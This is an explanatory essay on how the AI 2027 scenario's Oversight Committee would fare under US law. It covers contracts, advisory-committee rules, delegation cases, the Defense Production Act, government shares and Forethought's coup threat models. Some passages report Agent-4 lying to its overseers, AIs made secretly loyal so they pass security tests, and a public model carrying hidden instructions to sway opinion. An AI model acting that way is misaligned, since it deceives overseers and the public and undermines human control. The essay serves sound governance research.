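Companies often accept contractual limits on their management. A bank may forbid a borrower to take on more debt or sell a division without its consent. OpenBrain could likewise promise the Defense Department not to use a model in-house unless a committee agreed. The force of that promise would depend mostly on the penalty for breaking it. The department could stop paying, end the agreement or sue, but a committee vote would not allow it to enter a datacentre and shut down Agent-4. A company that could do without the contract could also leave. Anthropic refused the department's terms in February 2026 and survived the blacklisting that followed.

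The type of contract in the story is also an odd choice, because Congress created Other Transaction Authority for research, prototypes and the production that follows from them, not for running a supplier. Real terms are narrower. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the administration's new name for the Defense Department) quotes a clause that lets the department use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI adds that its technical setup will let it check that the department keeps to the limits. Under that agreement the company monitors the government, whereas in the scenario the government joins the company's management.

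If the committee voted 6–4 to continue, the president could still try to stop the work by other means, because a contract with one company doesn't cancel the powers that statutes give him.

### If the committee only advised

If the committee instead only advised the president, as the Interim Committee did in 1945, its private members would bring it under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a summary by the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, lists the main duties: public notice, a finding that the committee serves the public interest, a membership fairly balanced in its points of view, and open meetings. The current regulations, in eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), add that a committee can't meet until the government has filed a charter with the responsible House and Senate committees, among others. A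 federal officer must approve every meeting and attend all of it, and the committee must keep detailed minutes, even of closed sessions.

Balance would be awkward. The regulations tell agencies to consider which groups the advice might affect, and advice about Agent-4 would affect everybody.

The notice periods would matter more than usual. An agency must announce a new committee seven days before filing its charter, and announce a meeting seven days before holding it. If the two periods ran one after the other, OpenBrain would make nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress during those two weeks at the scenario's September pace. The president could avoid the first wait by creating the committee himself, and could shorten the second for reasons of national security.

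The committee could meet in secret more easily than the phrase "open meetings" suggests. An agency head can close a meeting by citing a legal exemption, and FAS's *Advisory Committee Meetings Often Closed, and More from CRS* reports that 71.1 percent of meetings were closed in fiscal year 2014. Under the law, Congress would reliably learn that the committee existed, what its duties were and roughly how many members it had. In *AI 2027*, voters are still trying to find that out at town halls 11 months after the first vote.

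Several exemptions might apply. The law doesn't cover the CIA's committees, committees made up wholly of federal employees, or those of the director of national intelligence if the director decides that security makes compliance impossible. Most important here, it doesn't cover committees that are "primarily operational", meaning they make or carry out government decisions under a statute or a presidential directive. The Oversight Committee would have a good claim to this exemption because it votes on what happens next. The rules on openness would therefore apply if it merely gave advice, but not once it had real power. Under an older edition of the official guidance, the Code of Federal Regulations' *41 C.F.R. Appendix A to Subpart A of Part 102–3*, however, private people could not take over federal decisions unless Congress authorised it or the president directed it.

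### Executives voting on public matters

A presidential directive might still not be enough. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and the miners' representatives set working hours for the whole industry, including competitors who had not agreed. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the people setting the rules had interests opposed to those of the people bound by them. Four years later, it upheld a revised coal law under which industry boards proposed prices and a federal commission made the final decision. Since then, courts have mostly asked whether the private participants work under officials who can reject their proposals.

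The Amtrak case complicated this a little. A 2008 law had Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, write performance standards jointly with a federal agency, and the freight railroads that own most of the track objected that Amtrak was a private company. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose, because the government owned most of its stock and controlled its board. The appeals court then objected instead that the law gave a self-interested company power over its competitors. In 2018 it struck out a provision for an arbitrator, which left the federal agency free to refuse anything Amtrak proposed, and let the rest of the scheme stand.

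The October vote probably passes this test. OpenBrain owns Agent-4 and may decide whether to use it, so the executives on the committee exercise no public power. By the following spring, the committee is deciding how much AI help each political party may have in a presidential election, and its rules govern AIs that work throughout the government. These are public matters that affect people who never consented. The split of seats also becomes important, because officials could hold anything from a third to two-thirds of the enlarged committee. With ten executives and five officials, the private members could outvote the government, which is the arrangement courts have been least willing to accept.

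### The Defense Production Act

In the slowdown ending, the forced sale of rivals' computing power under the Defense Production Act raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) surveyed 11 existing sources of authority over frontier AI and ranked this act as the most useful, but concluded that all 11 together would not amount to a proper licensing system. Title I of the act lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other orders and, on its face, allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks national defence requires. LawAI found no use of the allocation power since the Cold War, though a 2020 rule that kept scarce masks in the country came close. It thinks Title I could in theory be used to hold back AI developers, but that this would be unprecedented and is unlikely.

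Taking a company's datacentres goes further than redirecting its output. The act once had a title on requisitioning property, but Congress let that title lapse in 1953. In 1952, Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He did not rely on the act, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to seize the mills.

Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid the problem by having the rivals' leaders consent. They don't sue, and they accept token payments for their computing power in return for places in the merged project. The sale is lawful mainly in the sense that the people best placed to challenge it have agreed not to. The story leaves out the shareholders, who might object to a token payment for their company's most valuable asset. In August the White House had considered taking the datacentres outright, which would almost certainly have ended up in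 court.

Title 50 of the U.S. Code also protects anyone who obeys a Defense Production Act order from having to pay damages for doing so, even if a court later finds the order invalid. During the warrantless surveillance programme, fear of lawsuits kept one company from taking part and led another to ask for written assurances. Executives with a Defense Production Act order would have less reason to hesitate.

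Title I is temporary, which gives Congress a check that it lacks over a contract. The 2019 renewal ran until September 2025, and a president can use the power only while Congress keeps extending it.

Section 708 of the act is the nearest thing in federal law to a joint committee of labs and officials. When conditions may threaten national defence, the president can ask companies to work out a voluntary agreement. An official chairs the drafting meetings, and the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission take part, with a verbatim transcript. Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find in writing that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose, and Congress must receive a copy. The agreement lapses after five years unless officials renew it, and the attorney general can end it at any time. In exchange, the companies get a defence against antitrust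 suits.

LawAI suggests that labs could use such an agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities, or even to pause larger training runs or set an agreed pace for them. Section 708 may not cover a slowdown, because the FTC describes these agreements as a way to solve production and distribution problems that hurt defence preparedness. A lab could also decline to join. But an agreement would have given Congress a document before any whistleblower did, and a federal court in Washington can examine withheld transcripts and order their release. In 1991 Congress exempted activity under an approved agreement from the advisory committee law, but federal regulations still require any advisory committee that helps draft an agreement to comply with that law.

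### Bodies that exist, and shares that might

Congress has created one body to plan for AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), AGORA's database copy of part of the annual defence act, required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it, and the act names 11 other senior posts, including the second-in-command of each armed service. No lab has a seat, and the only place for outsiders is for representatives of defence "innovation centers", which may belong to networks that include private firms.

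The committee must write a policy for adopting systems that approach AGI, forecast how the technology will develop, assess what adversaries are doing, and work out how commanders can override an AI. It must meet at least every three months and report to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part of the report must be public. It has no authority over labs, but it could shorten the time officials take to understand what a new model implies, which was the slow step in *AI 2027*. Its mandate ends on 31 December 2027, and *AI 2027* describes that month as probably people's last chance to keep control.

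Companies and agencies sat together on the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2006 and abolished in 2025. The department exempted it from the advisory committee law so that power companies, banks and others could discuss their weaknesses with officials in private. The council could not issue orders. It shows that officials can hold confidential talks with industry without giving companies a vote.

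Shares would give the government a firmer hold on a lab than a contract does, since shareholders elect the directors. *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a June 2026 issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, relays reports that senior Trump administration officials had discussed taking stakes in the major AI companies, and that Sam Altman had pitched Trump on OpenAI voluntarily giving up some shares. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taxing large AI companies 50 percent of their stock to create a public wealth fund. The government's control would depend on the terms. Its 2025 stake in Intel came without a board seat, while its "golden share" in US Steel, obtained the same year, gave the president a veto over certain company decisions. A golden share in a lab could include a veto over internal deployment, and would do lawfully and openly much of what the Oversight Committee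 does by contract.

The drawback is that a government holding half of OpenBrain's stock would have profited when the company did, and so would have had one more reason to keep Agent-4 running.

### Knowledge and dependence

The Oversight Committee has practical advantages. It is in place within weeks, faster than Congress could pass a law, and its members can review evidence that would help hackers or China if it became public. It also includes people who understand the model. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, finds that expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tries to catch up. Officials deciding alone in October might not have understood the safety team's memo.

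The same concentration leaves the officials dependent on the company. Everyone who briefs the committee before the vote, on either side, works at OpenBrain, and so do the people who ran the tests. Training the overseers doesn't obviously fix this if the labs do the training. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026) announced an initiative to help oversight bodies build the expertise to supervise governments' use of AI. The initiative is useful, and it concerns the government's conduct more than OpenAI's, but a legislator who learned about AI from a lab would have trouble noticing what the lab had left out.

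Groupthink is a problem even when committee members are honest. In the slowdown ending by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the outside researchers who help catch Agent-4 lying also quintuple OpenBrain's alignment expertise and reduce groupthink. So the successful committee gets its best evidence by giving up some of the secrecy that was supposed to be an advantage.

### Three routes to a coup

A committee that understood and controlled its AI would still be dangerous to everyone else. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that systems better than top human experts at hacking, weapons design and strategy could let one person or a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Until now, every coup has needed helpers, who can refuse. Forethought's later article *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government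 deployment of AI* cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024.

AI could remove the need for helpers in three ways. The first is to replace people with systems loyal to one leader. Forethought imagines an army rushing robots into service under pressure from a rival. The robots must obey both the law and the head of state, but no one has settled which takes priority.

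The second way is secret loyalty. A chief executive who has replaced most of the staff with obedient AIs tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors, until some have passed the army's security tests and control weapons.

The third is exclusive access. A small group with sole use of the best systems could design new weapons, hack an army's existing robots, or plan better than its opponents. Forethought thinks controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

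None of this requires a misaligned AI, and a perfectly obedient one makes the first route easier. The risk is also higher when there is only one leading project, as in the slowdown ending.

Forethought recommends that developers forbid their AIs to help with a coup and have several independent groups test these rules. Developers should also audit models for secret loyalties, maintain security that even their own senior executives cannot get around, and share information and capabilities with independent parties. It says governments should write these duties into contracts and laws, build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. They should also avoid a centralised project unless other risks require one. Forethought concedes that a leader on the way to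 seizing power could remove many of these protections, but it expects some to be hard to remove and thinks others might prevent the opportunity from arising.

### What the committee's own rules would stop

The Oversight Committee's rules answer part of this, as the table shows.

| Route | The committee's safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AIs loyal to one leader | Orders the committee has approved outrank any individual's | The AIs still obey a group of ten to twenty people |
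| Secret loyalties | The full committee signs off changes to the Spec, and AIs refuse to help with unapproved ones | A change that the whole committee wants to hide |
| Exclusive access | All members can read the logs | People outside have weaker models and can't read the logs |

These are good rules against a plot by one member. Restoring models that reason in plain English also helps, because a method that reveals misaligned thoughts reveals hidden loyalties too.

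The president could weaken the requirement for full sign-off, however, by replacing officials who refused. If full sign-off means that every member must agree, each of the ten to twenty members has a veto, but the officials among them generally serve at the president's pleasure. The executives are the only members he can't dismiss, and he has just closed most of their companies' AGI projects.

The rules do not check the committee as a whole. In May 2028 the project gives the public a smaller version of its superintelligence, with undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. Every committee member could have read the logs, but the instructions stayed in place. According to the summary of AI 2027, this ending gives senior company and government officials "power over the fate of humanity".

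Small changes would let outsiders use the same records. Forethought proposes treating logs of the government's AI use as federal records and having software automatically report suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or a court like the one that handles surveillance warrants. It also proposes letting whistleblowers in secret programmes talk to Congress. The Defense Department's inspector general could help too, and might already have jurisdiction because the committee is based on a defence contract. However, the NSA's inspector general had to wait ten months for clearance to examine Stellar Wind.

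### A board with a statute behind it

A fuller alternative comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, who takes no position on whether the government should run such a project and asks how to make one safer. The proposal has seven features:

- reporting rules that carry bad news from technical staff to the leadership
- protocols for pausing
- a board with binding authority
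- an audit team, and a separate team that estimates risk
- a division to follow foreign projects and prepare for diplomacy
- research on verifying international agreements
- limits on automated AI research

The reporting rules borrow from CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence that began in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Any technical worker could halt a training run, and keeping it halted would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt.

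The board is the part most directly comparable to the Oversight Committee. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to include civilian technical experts and have legal authority from Congress, and contrasts this with the Interim Committee's purely advisory panel of physicists. One model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three from one party, all confirmed by the Senate. That process would resolve most of the legal doubts about OpenBrain's committee, because the members would be public officials using powers Congress gave them.

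The voting rule would also have changed the story. At each checkpoint, including internal deployment and any expansion of a model's permissions, staff would have to make a positive case that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify what fraction counts as a supermajority. On a ten-member board, a two-thirds rule would require seven votes, so the 6–4 vote to continue in the race ending would have failed and Agent-4 would have been stopped, whereas six votes would have been enough under a three-fifths rule. The burden of proof matters at least as much. In October the executives win by arguing that the evidence of misalignment is inconclusive, but under this rule inconclusive evidence would be a reason to stop.

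Finding qualified, independent members for the board would be difficult. Most people who know frontier models well work for the labs, and most of the 111 AI experts in a survey cited by Hastings-Woodhouse had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. The proposal would recruit from CAISI and from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research. It would also restrict the board to technical safety to limit its power, but it acknowledges that fear of a rival could still influence safety judgements. It does not address the wider problem of concentrated power.

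Congress would also have to pass the law before anyone needed it. Forethought expects a government-led project to take shape in a crisis, when officials will use whatever template already exists. It wants someone to draft a template now that includes outside audits, an expiry date and a governing board with members from several institutions. The fictional White House had no such template in October, so it amended the contract it already had.
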